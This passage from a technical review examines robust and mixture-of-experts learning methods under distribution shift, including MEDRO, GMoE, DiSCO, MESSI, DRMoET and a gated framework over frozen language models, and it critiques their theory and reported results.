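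The gate adds half a point on average. Most of that comes from MetaShift and Living17, and on three datasets the mean doesn't change. The gate also uses labelled validation data in a way that the methods in the other columns do not. The distance-based ensembles of To and colleagues use such data to train their heads and need no group labels in the training set. Both papers give figures with group-labelled validation data and standard ERM features for five of the datasets above: Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, MultiNLI and MetaShift. On these five, the ensembles average 82.6% and gated MEDRO 82.4%. The ensembles do better on Waterbirds and MetaShift, and MEDRO on the other three.

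### New hospitals, cameras and countries

The paper tests MEDRO on domains absent from training, using three WILDS datasets. MEDRO averages the heads' outputs here too, since the paper evaluates the gate only on SubpopBench. The baseline figures come from earlier work. Higher is better in every row.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | GroupDRO | HeckmanDG | MEDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | accuracy (%) | 84.2 ± 2.1 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 87.3 ± 2.4 | 87.8 ± 1.9 |
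| iWildCam | macro F1 (%) | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 31.5 ± 0.8 |
| PovertyMap | average correlation | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
| PovertyMap | worst-group correlation | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.04 | 0.49 ± 0.03 |

HeckmanDG, an earlier method by Kahng and others, models how examples come to be selected into each training domain and corrects for that selection.

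MEDRO leads ERM by 3.6 points on Camelyon17, where both started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Over ten runs, that lead is about four times its standard error, which is good evidence of some improvement. MEDRO also leads GroupDRO by 19 points, but this doesn't show that MEDRO is the better method, because GroupDRO did not start from a pretrained network and the paper gives no result for it with the same pretraining.

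On iWildCam, MEDRO matches ERM and avoids GroupDRO's large drop in performance, helped by data augmentation that Jeong and colleagues enabled for this dataset. CORAL, which aligns features across domains, scores higher at 32.8%. On PovertyMap, MEDRO's lead over ERM is smaller than the spread in ERM's results. HeckmanDG's results are within the spread of MEDRO's on all four measures. Of the three datasets, only Camelyon17 gives clear evidence that MEDRO outperforms ERM on new domains.

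### When the features become invariant

Jeong and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect success on new domains. Features are invariant in their sense if the label has the same probabilities given the features in every training domain, $P_i(Y\mid\phi(x))=P_j(Y\mid\phi(x))$. They prove that MEDRO's features have this property under two assumptions:

- each head, together with the features, makes the best possible prediction on its own domain;
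- each head has the same loss on every other domain as on its own, so $R_{ij}=R_{ii}$ for all $i$ and $j$.

The idea of the proof is that a head which is optimal in its own domain and does equally well in another must be optimal there too. If the same predictions are optimal in two domains, the labels must depend on the features in the same way in both.

That last step works for cross-entropy, where the best prediction is the full set of label probabilities, but it fails if the loss just counts errors. Suppose two kinds of input are equally common. In one domain, label 1 has a probability of 90% for the first kind and 70% for the second, and a second domain swaps these figures. Always predicting label 1 is optimal in both domains, with an error of 20%, even though the label probabilities differ. The squared error in PovertyMap has a similar weakness, because it only identifies the average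 outcome.

The assumptions are also demanding. To show that heads can stay close to optimal, the paper bounds their total excess loss on their own domains by $\gamma(M_{\text{best}}-M^*)$, where $M_{\text{best}}$ is the largest $R_{ij}$ when every head is optimal on its own domain and $M^*$ is the largest $R_{ij}$ at MEDRO's solution. In the two-group example with $\gamma=0.5$, $M_{\text{best}}=1$ and $M^*=0.64$, so the bound is 0.18, and the actual excess is 0.08. But the losses at that solution are far from equal, at 0.04 with the right head and 0.64 with the wrong one.

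When both assumptions do hold, every head is optimal on every training domain, and the domains must already agree about the labels of any inputs they share. The proposition therefore describes a situation in which MEDRO would need only one head. It also covers only the training domains, and the relationship between features and labels could still be different at a new hospital.

### Other ways to prepare for the wrong expert

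Direct follow-up work on MEDRO is scarce, though *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026), on generating artificial outliers, cites it. Other recent work pursues similar aims by different means. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) combines gated experts with worst-case training for unlabelled groups. Jo et al. (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, enlarge the set of distributions to allow changes in each group's own data as well as in the groups' proportions. Adding heads to GroupDRO does not cover changes within a group. Jo et al. also built tests in which a minority group changes between training and use, and report that existing robust methods consistently fail on them.

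The problem of mismatched experts that MEDRO addresses arises more literally in large language models that route each token to a few of many small expert networks. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, treat the experts in each layer as the groups of a DRO problem. They assign each expert a share of the loss on the tokens it processes, in proportion to its routing weight and the size of its output, and put more weight on experts with a high total loss. The average score on seven tasks rose from 54.0% to 55.2% for a model with 746 million parameters and from 66.3% to 67.7% for one with 10.3 billion.

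They also tested misrouting directly by replacing each token's chosen experts with ones the router had ranked in the middle. The loss per token rose from 3.187 to 7.249 with ordinary training and from 3.182 to 7.071 with the robust method. The increase was 4.3% smaller with the robust method, but the loss still more than doubled, so its experts were far from interchangeable.

As with MEDRO, the worst case may not be what produces the gain. Teng and colleagues update the expert weights $\mu$ from the smoothed losses $\hat\ell$ by

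$$\mu\leftarrow\mathrm{softmax}(\mu+\eta\hat\ell).$$

GroupDRO's update would have $\log\mu$ in place of $\mu$, which lets differences in loss accumulate over time, but in this update they do not accumulate. With the best setting for the smaller model, $\eta=0.001$, two experts whose losses differ by 1 get weights only about 0.1% apart. Unless the losses assigned to them differ by hundreds, the experts get almost equal weight in training. The improvement could then come from another effect of the method, such as the extra weight it gives to tokens that produce large expert outputs.

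## Experts routed inside one network

MEDRO puts its experts at the end of a network and by default averages them. A sparse mixture-of-experts layer sits inside the network, and its router picks a few experts for each small piece of the input. The router needs no domain label and trains together with the experts, whereas the language models in the next section are frozen. In image tests, this architecture raised accuracy on new domains by about two points. Researchers have since added training objectives to make the experts more diverse, align their features across domains, or protect against routing errors. They report further gains, but their ablations only partly support their explanations.

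### Scores, selection and load balancing

A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, splits its input into tokens, which in an image are small square patches. Each block of a transformer lets the tokens exchange information and then passes every token through a small feed-forward network. A sparse layer replaces that one network with $E$ of them, which serve as the experts. For a token $x$, the router computes a score $s_i$ for each expert, keeps the set $T(x)$ of the $k$ highest-scoring experts, and adds up their weighted outputs $h_i(x)$:

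$$o(x)=\sum_{i\in T(x)}p_i(x)\,h_i(x),\qquad p_i(x)=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{r\in T(x)}\exp(s_r)}.$$

If four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and $k=2$, the first two get weights of 73% and 27%, and the other two are not run. A developer can therefore add parameters without adding much computation per token. The larger model that Teng and colleagues trained has 10.3 billion parameters but uses only 1.7 billion for each token.

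An expert that receives few tokens learns slowly, so the router may select it even less often. Most training recipes counter this with a load-balancing penalty proportional to

$$E\sum_{i=1}^{E}f_iP_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens for which the router selects expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the expert's average weight. With four experts and $k=1$, this equals 1 when all experts are equally busy and 4 when one expert gets every token. Another technique adds a bias to each expert's score before the selection, and raises the bias after any batch in which the expert got fewer tokens than average.

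Equal traffic doesn't make the experts equally good, and a strong penalty can send tokens to experts that suit them less well.

### Does the architecture help by itself?

In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested sparse layers on DomainBed, the benchmark on which few training methods had clearly beaten ERM. Their model, GMoE, is a vision transformer with sparse layers in two of its later blocks. The table gives accuracy in per cent on held-out domains. All three networks were trained with ERM, and the means are calculated from the eight reported scores.

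| Dataset | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | GMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 | 86.2 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 42.0 | 48.5 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| SVIRO | 85.7 | 89.6 | 90.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| FMoW | 40.6 | 44.8 | 46.6 |
| **Mean** | **67.3** | **69.1** | **71.3** |

GMoE beat the same transformer without experts on every dataset, by 2.2 points on average. More than a third of the total gain came from Terra Incognita, where the plain transformer had done worse than ResNet50. GMoE's larger size may also explain part of the gain. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports about 33.8 million parameters for GMoE and 21.7 million for the plain transformer.

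A harder test used only the paintings in DomainNet for training. Average accuracy on the other five kinds of picture was 27.0% for ResNet50, 31.4% for the plain transformer and 31.9% for GMoE. Switching from ResNet50 to the transformer therefore added 4.4 percentage points, while adding the experts gained only another 0.5.

Li and colleagues explain GMoE's advantage by how well a network's structure matches its task. Suppose the correct function splits into $n$ simpler functions $f_1,\dots,f_n$, and the network has a module $\mathcal N_i$ for each. The alignment value is

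$$n\cdot\max_i\ \mathcal M(f_i,\mathcal N_i),$$

where $\mathcal M(f_i,\mathcal N_i)$ is the number of examples that module $\mathcal N_i$ needs to learn $f_i$ to a given accuracy. They assume that one function predicts the labels in both training and test data, and that a shortcut fits the training data but fails on the test data. If the alignment value of the correct function is no larger than the training set, ERM does well on the test data. If the shortcut has such a low value, ERM does badly.

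They then argue that recognising an object takes conditional rules, such as checking the shape of a patch if it shows an elephant's trunk. In a sparse layer, the router can act as the condition and the experts as the branches. With $N$ experts and $k=1$, the alignment value is $N+1$ times the number of examples that the hardest part requires. As an invented example, suppose a task has four branches, an expert needs $1{,}000j^2$ examples to learn $j$ of them, and the router needs fewer than 1,000. The value is then 32,000 with one expert, 12,000 with two, 5,000 with four and 9,000 with eight. Adding experts lowers the value until each branch has its own expert, and after that it raises the value because only the multiplier changes.

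Conditional rules can express shortcuts too, such as "if the background is forest, answer landbird", so this argument doesn't establish that experts favour the correct function. The theorem also assumes a fixed limit on the ratio of each feature value's probability in the test data to its probability in training, so it doesn't apply to domains with entirely new features.

The experts seemed to specialise by content. In a test on bird photographs and stylised copies of them, one expert mostly handled patches of the head, another the breast and belly, and two others the background. Li and colleagues chose a router that compares the direction of a token's features with a learned vector for each expert. They expected an ordinary router to group patches by drawing style instead. A router that sorts by content has to recognise a bird's head, which may be easier in a new domain than identifying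 the domain.

On OfficeHome, however, Nguyen and colleagues found that the outputs of GMoE's experts were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92. The router also rarely used about half of the experts. In their tests, GMoE beat the plain transformer by 2.3 points on four DomainBed datasets, compared with 2.9 in the original results.

### Diverse experts for graphs

Molecules, sentences and social networks can all take the form of graphs, in which edges connect nodes. Two molecules may be active against a virus because of different groups of atoms, so a model that looks for one common cause can miss some of them. Sun, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse and Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore let each expert select its own part of the graph. Their method, DiSCO, works in three steps:

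1. A shared network computes features for every node.
2. Each expert scores the edges, keeps some of them, and classifies the remaining subgraph with its own network.
3. A gate weights the experts' class scores, using statistics such as each expert's confidence.

All the experts run on every graph, so the design saves no computation. "Sparse" here means that the gate concentrates its weight on a few experts.

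Training penalises each expert for its own error in proportion to its gate weight, as Jacobs and colleagues did in 1991. Other loss terms penalise experts for selecting similar edges and for keeping too many or too few of them. The gate learns to favour the experts with the lowest loss on each training graph, and needs no domain labels.

Sun and colleagues derive a bound that separates two sources of error. For a new environment, let $i^*$ be the expert that suits it best, $\pi_{i^*}$ that expert's gate weight, and $\Gamma$ the largest amount by which another expert's loss exceeds its loss. Cross-entropy is convex in the class scores, so the loss of the blend is at most the weighted average of the experts' losses. Replacing the loss of every other expert with the highest one gives

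$$\ell_{\text{blend}}\ \le\ \ell_{i^*}+(1-\pi_{i^*})\,\Gamma.$$

If expert $i^*$ comes within $\varepsilon_{\text{cov}}$ of the lowest achievable risk $R^*$, the risk of the whole system is at most

$$R^*+\varepsilon_{\text{cov}}+\mathbb E\big[(1-\pi_{i^*})\,\Gamma\big].$$

Let $R^*=0.10$, $\varepsilon_{\text{cov}}=0.05$ and $\Gamma=2$. The bound is 0.25 if the gate always gives the right expert 95% of the weight, but 1.15 if it gives only 50%. Diversity may make a good expert more likely to exist, but it also tends to increase $\Gamma$, so a wrong choice adds more to the bound.

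The theory assumes that every new environment has a suitable expert, but ensuring this is the hardest part of handling domain shift. It also doesn't show that a gate trained on familiar environments will select that expert. A gate that relies on confidence can choose the wrong expert when inputs are unfamiliar.

The experiments used six tests from GOOD, a benchmark of graphs with distribution shifts. The table shows results for four of them and the mean of all six, each averaged over five runs. Results are accuracies in per cent, except on the HIV data, where they are ROC-AUC. The Motif graphs are artificial, and a small pattern in each determines its label. LECI, which looks for a single causal subgraph, had the best mean among the earlier methods.

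| Method | HIV, new scaffolds | HIV, new sizes | Motif, new base graphs | Motif, new sizes | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.9 | 58.1 | 64.3 | 54.3 | 64.2 |
| GroupDRO | 67.1 | 56.9 | 62.6 | 52.0 | 62.8 |
| LECI | 74.3 | 65.8 | 85.7 | 71.9 | 73.5 |
| DiSCO, 1 expert | 67.1 | 63.5 | 89.3 | 65.3 | 70.8 |
| DiSCO, 4 experts | 70.7 | 65.4 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 74.7 |
| DiSCO, 8 experts | 71.6 | 67.0 | 92.8 | 75.5 | 75.3 |

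With eight experts, DiSCO's mean is 11 points above ERM's, but a single expert provides 6.6 of those points. Selecting a subgraph therefore seems to matter more than having several experts. More experts helped most clearly on Motif graphs of new sizes, where accuracy rose by about ten points.

Removing the penalty on similar selections lowered the mean by 2.8 points, and removing the gate's training objective lowered it by 2.6. Removing the penalty on the number of edges lowered it by 5.5, mostly because accuracy on Motif graphs with new base structures fell to 67.5%. Sun and colleagues chose DiSCO's settings using out-of-distribution validation graphs, which a developer facing an unknown shift may not have.

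### Aligning only some of the domains

CORAL and similar methods train features to have the same distribution in every training domain. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this can discard features that predict the label in only some of the domains. In their method, MESSI, each expert instead aligns the domains and classes that the router sends to it.

An example with four domains and two features supports the argument. In domains 1 and 2, the first feature equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and the second is noise. In domains 3 and 4, the features swap roles. With one expert for domains 1 and 2 and another for domains 3 and 4, every prediction would be right if the system knew which pair an input came from.

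But the router receives only the input. If the noise is also +1 or −1 with equal probability, all four combinations of the features are equally common in every domain, so the input doesn't indicate which expert to use. Both experts are right when the features agree. When they disagree, no router can be right more than half the time in both pairs of domains, so the best possible worst-domain accuracy is 75%.

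A classifier that uses only the sum of the two features does equally well, reaching 75%. The sum is invariant because, in all four domains, it is 2 or 0 with equal probability for label +1 and −2 or 0 with equal probability for label −1. With this kind of noise, the sum is therefore a counterexample to the proof's conclusion that an invariant representation must suppress at least one of the two features.

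MESSI adds six experts and a router to the end of a vision transformer. It uses domain labels during training but not afterwards. Let $\rho_{i,c}$ be the average weight that the router gives an expert on images of class $c$ from domain $i$. Training penalises the distance between the expert's outputs for that class in domains $i$ and $j$, multiplied by

$$a_{ijc}=\sigma(4\rho_{i,c})\,\sigma(4\rho_{j,c}),$$

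where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

This factor is less selective than the argument requires. It is 0.96 when an expert handles all images of a class and still 0.25 when the expert handles none. If the router sent each class to a single expert, the other five experts would together have more than half of the alignment weight for that class.

Other penalties push the router to choose confidently and use the experts equally, and push the experts to produce different outputs. Mean accuracy on four DomainBed datasets was 61.9% for the plain transformer, 64.2% for GMoE and 66.2% for MESSI. This version of MESSI measures distances with optimal transport, the idea behind the Wasserstein distance, and each training step took about six times as long as GMoE's. A faster version with a simpler distance reached 64.3%, about the same as GMoE.

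The ablations on PACS show how the parts interact. The table gives accuracy on held-out domains for the same architecture.

| | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Without the other penalties | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| With the other penalties | 86.9% | 90.9% |

Neither addition helped alone, but together they gained 1.8 points over the same architecture trained with ERM. The choice of weights mattered, since aligning all classes and domains equally gave 87.1%. But most of MESSI's 4.7-point advantage over the plain transformer, which scored 86.2%, remained without any of the new objectives.

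A more basic doubt is whether MESSI divides images among its experts. On PACS, the standard deviation of average use across its six experts was 0.36. It would be 0.37 if one expert received every image, or 0.41 with the sample formula. One expert therefore received between about 90% and 97% of the total weight. That expert would then align almost all classes and domains, which is close to the global alignment that MESSI is supposed to avoid. The balancing penalty is too weak to prevent this, because sending every image to one expert adds only 0.017 to the loss.

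Another diagnostic fits this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues compared MESSI's alignment weights with those of separately trained control models, expert by expert. They found a correlation of −0.20 on all four datasets and concluded that MESSI had learned a different pattern of alignment. But if two six-expert models each sent everything to a single expert, and those two experts had different numbers, the correlation would be exactly −1/5. Expert numbers are arbitrary, so such a correlation doesn't show which domains the models align. However, only 38% of MESSI's experts had negligible use on OfficeHome, which is some evidence against a complete collapse.

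MESSI's features are also far from invariant. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the source domain from the features. It was right 89.5% of the time at the alignment strength that worked best, compared with 93.4% without alignment. When they increased the alignment until the classifier performed close to chance, accuracy on the target domain fell to 16.1%.

MESSI also did well on the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, with a macro F1 of 33.2 on new cameras compared with 26.7 for GMoE. On new photographs from the training cameras, the scores were 51.1 and 47.3. The larger lead on new cameras is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out the same transformer without experts and doesn't report variation between runs.

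### Experts as the groups of a worst-case objective

DRMoET, a method from Teng and colleagues, treats the experts of a language model as the groups of a worst-case objective. It aims to limit the harm when the router sends a token to an expert that has had little training on similar tokens.

An expert has no loss of its own, because the model makes one prediction after all its layers have run. DRMoET therefore assigns each expert part of the loss $\ell_j$ on every token $j$ that it processes. For expert $i$ in layer $l$ and a batch of $N$ tokens, the attributed loss is

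$$\ell_{l,i}=\frac1N\sum_{j:\,i\in T_l(x_j)}p_{l,i}(x_j)\,\|h_{l,i}(x_j)\|\,\ell_j.$$

The factor in front of $\ell_j$ is the expert's routing weight times the size of its output. Training treats this factor as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss simply by shrinking the outputs.

After each batch, the method updates a running average of the attributed losses, $\hat\ell_{l,i}\leftarrow\beta\hat\ell_{l,i}+(1-\beta)\ell_{l,i}$, which starts at zero. It then updates the expert weights of each layer by the softmax rule given in the previous section, with step size $\eta$. Finally, it takes a gradient step on the weighted sum

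$$\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\mu_{l,i}\,\ell_{l,i}.$$

This requires no additional pass through the network, and training was no slower than usual.

The attributed loss is a total, while GroupDRO uses the average loss of each group. Suppose two experts produce outputs of size 1. The first receives 40% of the routing weight and has a token loss of 2.5, and the second receives 10% and has a token loss of 4. Their attributed losses are 1.0 and 0.4, so the method gives more weight to the first expert, although the second predicts worse. Load balancing reduces this problem by keeping traffic nearly equal, but an expert with large outputs can still have the highest attributed loss.

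### Results for DRMoET

In the model with 10.3 billion parameters, DRMoET raised the average score across seven tasks by 1.4 points. Scores rose on five tasks, two of them by more than three points, and fell slightly on the other two. Load balancing by adjustable biases scored 1.9 points below ordinary training.

The remaining tests used the smaller model, which has 746 million parameters. In the misrouting test from the previous section, the loss more than doubled with either kind of training. Perplexity rose from 24 to about 1,400 with ordinary training and to about 1,200 with DRMoET, so neither model would be usable. The test doesn't show how much DRMoET would help with the errors that routers usually make, because it replaces all the chosen experts at once, while a milder error might replace one of them with the next in the ranking.

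On 60,000 examples from six benchmark families not used in training, DRMoET made the experts more alike but did not improve them on average.

| Expert loss on unseen data | Ordinary | DRMoET | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.151 | 3.157 | +0.2% |
| Range | 1.018 | 0.947 | −7.0% |
| Standard deviation | 0.241 | 0.236 | −2.1% |

A narrower range can mean that the worst expert improved, that the best one got worse, or both, and the published figures don't show which happened. On familiar validation data, the worst expert's loss fell by 2.1% while the mean stayed almost the same. When Teng and colleagues sorted the experts by traffic, loss rose by 0.4% for the busiest third and fell by 0.7% for the middle third and 0.4% for the least busy third. These changes are in the intended direction but very small.

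### What the worst-case part contributes

The update rule keeps the expert weights close to equal unless the attributed losses differ greatly. In the smaller model, with 32 experts per layer and $\eta=0.001$, an expert would get twice the weight of each of the others only if its smoothed loss were about 660 higher than theirs.

The paper doesn't report attributed losses, but one can estimate their scale. Within a layer, they add up to roughly the average token loss times the average size $H$ of the expert outputs. With a token loss of 3.2, the sum is $3.2H$, or $0.1H$ per expert. An output vector of 1,000 numbers of typical size 1 has $H\approx32$, so the average attributed loss is about 3 per expert. An expert with twice that loss would get only about 0.3% more weight than the others. A large effect on the weights would require outputs hundreds of times bigger.

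The theory has the same difficulty. Teng and colleagues show that their update maximises a regularised objective,

$$\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\mu_{l,i}R_{l,i}+\frac1\eta\sum_{l}\Big(-\sum_i\mu_{l,i}\log\mu_{l,i}+\frac12\sum_i\mu_{l,i}^2\Big),$$

where $R_{l,i}$ is the expected attributed loss. The added term is largely an entropy, which is highest when the weights are equal, and a small $\eta$ makes it dominate. Apart from a constant, the maximum of this objective can exceed the true worst-expert loss by as much as $L\log E/\eta$, where $L$ is the number of expert layers. With $L=8$, $E=32$ and $\eta=0.001$, that is about 27,700.

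Even if one expert in each layer accounted for the entire loss, the worst-expert loss summed over the layers would be only about $8\times3.2H=25.6H$. The bound permits an error larger than this unless $H$ exceeds about 1,080, so at ordinary output sizes it doesn't show that the method comes close to minimising the worst expert's loss. The convergence theorem applies to the regularised objective and replaces the abrupt choice of the top $k$ experts with a smooth one.

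The experiments show no clear effect of the step size either. If worst-case weighting produced the gain, the gain should fade as $\eta$ approaches zero, but in the smaller model it was about the same at the smallest step size as at the largest. Ordinary training scored 54.0%, and DRMoET scored 54.9%, 54.4%, 55.2% and 54.9% as $\eta$ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001 in tenfold steps.

Two other ablations each remove one part of the method. The first sets $\beta=1$, which keeps the running average at its starting value of zero, so the expert weights stay equal under the published update. The model still gives more weight to tokens that produce large expert outputs. The second attributes loss by routing weight alone, ignoring output size. The table gives averages over five tasks, with $\eta=0.001$ for the three variants of DRMoET.

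| Training | Expert weights can change | Output size counts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | no | 60.96% |
| DRMoET, $\beta=1$ | no | yes | 61.39% |
| DRMoET, routing weight only | yes | no | 61.38% |
| DRMoET, $\beta=0.999$ | yes | yes | 62.63% |

The measured gain is 1.67 points with changing weights and about a quarter of that with equal weights, a difference of 1.24 points. If this difference is real, the emphasis on tokens with large outputs, which the previous section suggested as a possible cause, explains only a small part of the gain. But weights that differ by a fraction of a per cent are unlikely to add 1.24 points, so either the attributed losses are much larger than estimated here or much of the difference is due to chance.

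Teng and colleagues report no repeated runs, so chance is a serious possible explanation for the differences in their scores. They point out that DRMoET beat ordinary training at every setting they tried, which makes some overall gain more plausible but doesn't show whether settings that differ by a point really perform differently. With $\beta=0.9$ the score was 61.96%, and with $\beta=0.99$ it was 61.52%, below the scores on either side. Random variation could easily produce such a dip.

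DRMoET also changes the strength of the load-balancing penalty relative to the prediction loss. With equal expert weights, it multiplies the prediction loss by about $LH/E$, or $H/4$ in the smaller model, and leaves the penalty unchanged. For $H=32$, this would make the penalty eight times weaker relative to the prediction loss. A fair control would be an ordinary model trained with a correspondingly weaker penalty. Repeating the $\beta=1$ and $\beta=0.999$ runs from several random starting points, and recording the expert weights, would show whether the worst-case objective contributes to the gain.

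## A robust gate over frozen language models

The routers in the previous section are trained together with their experts. A developer who combines complete language models from several owners may be able to run them but not change them, and in that case can train only the gate. In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, Corinna Cortes, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong look for one gate that works well on every mixture of the experts' training data. They extend the distribution-weighted rule from predicting labels to generating text.

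In the experiments, the gated model had a lower loss than a single model of about the same size. The theory doesn't explain this result, because its limit for single models also applies to gated models.

### Distances between distributions of text

A language model gives every sequence of tokens a probability. If texts come from a distribution $P$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a model $\pi$ is

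$$D(P\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_xP(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)}.$$

This is the model's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss any model could reach, so it is a form of excess loss. Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A model that gives every text half its true probability has a divergence of $\log2\approx0.69$ nats.

Let $P_q=\sum_kq_kP_k$ be a mixture of $K$ domains. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the domains differ by averaging their divergences from the mixture:

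$$J_q=\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_kD(P_k\,\|\,P_q).$$

It is zero if the domains are identical. If no text occurs in more than one domain, it equals the entropy of the proportions, $H(q)=-\sum_kq_k\log q_k$. This entropy is $\log K$ for equal shares and zero when one domain makes up the whole mixture.

### Keeping the total probability at one

Let expert $\pi_k$ have a divergence of $\varepsilon_k$ from its own domain. The gate gives each expert a weight $g_k(x)$ that depends on the text, and the combined model is

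$$\pi_g(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k(x)\,\pi_k(x).$$

The weights for each text sum to one. For a classifier that would be enough, but a language model's probabilities must also sum to one over all texts. Suppose two experts are perfect and their domains share no texts. A gate that leaves each text entirely to its own expert gives each domain a total probability of one, which makes two altogether. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong therefore allow only normalised gates, for which $\sum_x\pi_g(x)=1$. (They sum over the training texts. Real experts also give probability to other texts, so the sum has to cover every possible text.)

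The best gate solves

$$\min_g\ \max_q\ D(P_q\,\|\,\pi_g).$$

The mixtures are the same as in GroupDRO. For a fixed gate, the divergence is convex in $q$, so the worst mixture is always a single domain.

### The existence theorem

The main theorem states that some normalised gate $g^*$ satisfies, for every mixture,

$$D(P_q\,\|\,\pi_{g^*})\ \le\ \log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\varepsilon_k}-H^*-J_q.$$

The first term is the capacity cost. If all experts have the same error $\varepsilon$, it equals $\varepsilon+\log K$, where $\log K$ comes from dividing one unit of probability among $K$ experts.

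The overlap term $H^*$ measures the uncertainty about which expert produced a text, averaged over the worst-case proportions. Overlap lowers the bound because less probability is wasted when experts assign it to the same texts. The diversity term $J_q$ also lowers the bound when the test mixture contains several distinct domains.

The table applies the theorem to two experts with errors of 0.1.

| Domains and test mixture | Capacity cost | Overlap | Diversity | Bound |
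|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared texts, equal shares | 0.79 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| No shared texts, one domain only | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Identical domains and experts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.10 |

The proof replaces the divergence from the mixture with $\sum_kq_kD(P_k\|\pi_g)$, which is linear in $q$ and has the same worst case. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a gate and a set of proportions from which neither side of the game can improve. To bound the gate's loss, the proof compares it with a gate that uses the same weights, proportional to $e^{\varepsilon_k}$, for every text.

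The existence theorem doesn't establish that a gate responding to the text has any advantage over a constant gate. The paper proves that if the domains share no texts, every constant gate has a worst-case divergence of at least $\log\sum_ke^{\varepsilon_k}$, and it presents this as a barrier that a gate responding to the text can overcome. But the theorem's upper bound for a single domain is the same number.

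### The cost of not knowing the domain

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong conclude that the worst-case divergence is at most the largest $\varepsilon_k$ when the domains share no texts. This bound holds for balanced mixtures, but the following argument, which is not in the paper, shows that it can fail for individual domains.

A normalised model's probabilities sum to one, so at least one of two such domains gets no more than half of the total. Even if the model distributes that share perfectly among the domain's texts, its divergence from the domain is at least $\log 2$. With $K$ domains, the divergence from at least one of them is at least $\log K$. This holds for any language model, with or without a gate.

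The table shows the result for two perfect experts with equal weights.

| Share of domain 1 | Divergence from the mixture | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Average divergence from the domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 0.611 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The paper's appendix on the geometry of the bound is more careful than its main text. It gives the bound as $\log\sum_ke^{\varepsilon_k}-H(q)$ and shows that the terms cancel for balanced mixtures. For a single domain, $H(q)=0$, so nothing cancels. Another appendix gives an example with errors of 0.01 and 0.5 and a worst case close to 0.5, but the worst case can't be below 0.69 if the two domains share no texts.

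A gate that responds to the text can still help a little. With equal errors, the best constant gate has a worst case of $\varepsilon+\log K$. No model can get below $\log K$, so responding to the text can lower the worst case by at most $\varepsilon$.

The unavoidable extra loss is small for long texts. Over 128 tokens, $\log 2$ is 0.005 nats per token. This loss comes from having to predict which domain a text will come from, and it can disappear when the user supplies that information. One of the paper's examples combines a French and a German translation expert. If the prompt asks for French and the model only has to write the translation, the gate can rely entirely on the French expert. The earlier rule for predictors covers the same situation, since predictors receive their input and don't have to predict it.

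### An identity that holds for every model

The paper's case against single models rests on the identity

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_kD(P_k\,\|\,\pi)=D(P_q\,\|\,\pi)+J_q.$$

The paper describes $J_q$ as interference in a single model when its domains differ. In the existence theorem for gated models, $J_q$ appears with a minus sign, and the paper calls it a gain.

However, the identity holds for every distribution $\pi$, as the paper's own derivation states, and the proof of the existence theorem applies it to the gated model. The signs differ because one statement concerns the average divergence from the separate domains and the other concerns the divergence from their mixture. The table above is for a gated model, and in each row the second and third columns add up to the fourth.

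Cortes, Mohri and Zhong also conclude that the gated model must outperform a single model whenever the largest $\varepsilon_k$ is below $J_q$. The first row is a counterexample, because a single model that has exactly learned the balanced mixture performs as well as the gated one, even though the largest $\varepsilon_k$ is 0 and $J_q$ is 0.693.

The appendix states the comparison formally as Theorem D.1. If $\varepsilon_k$ is the lowest error that the family of single models can reach on domain $k$, the best model retrained on the mixture, $\hat\pi_q$, satisfies

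$$D(P_q\,\|\,\hat\pi_q)\ \ge\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\varepsilon_k-J_q.$$

This bound is correct, but it becomes weaker as the domains become more different, and the paper's argument requires the opposite. With errors of 0.1 and two equally common domains that share no texts, the bound is −0.59, which is trivial because a divergence can't be negative. The same bound applies to a gated model that does no better on each domain than the best specialist.

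Gated models can still have practical advantages. A single network may have too little capacity for all the domains, or conflicting gradients may keep it from reaching the best solution in training. With separate experts, a developer can also add an expert for a new domain without retraining the others. But the gate in this paper trains on texts from every domain, so the data owners would have to share at least some of their data.

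The paper also describes a case where retraining should outperform the gate. One expert is trained on texts about cats, another on texts about dogs, and the new data include comparisons of the two. No mixture of the original domains contains such comparisons, so the gate's guarantee does not cover them.

### Training with three players

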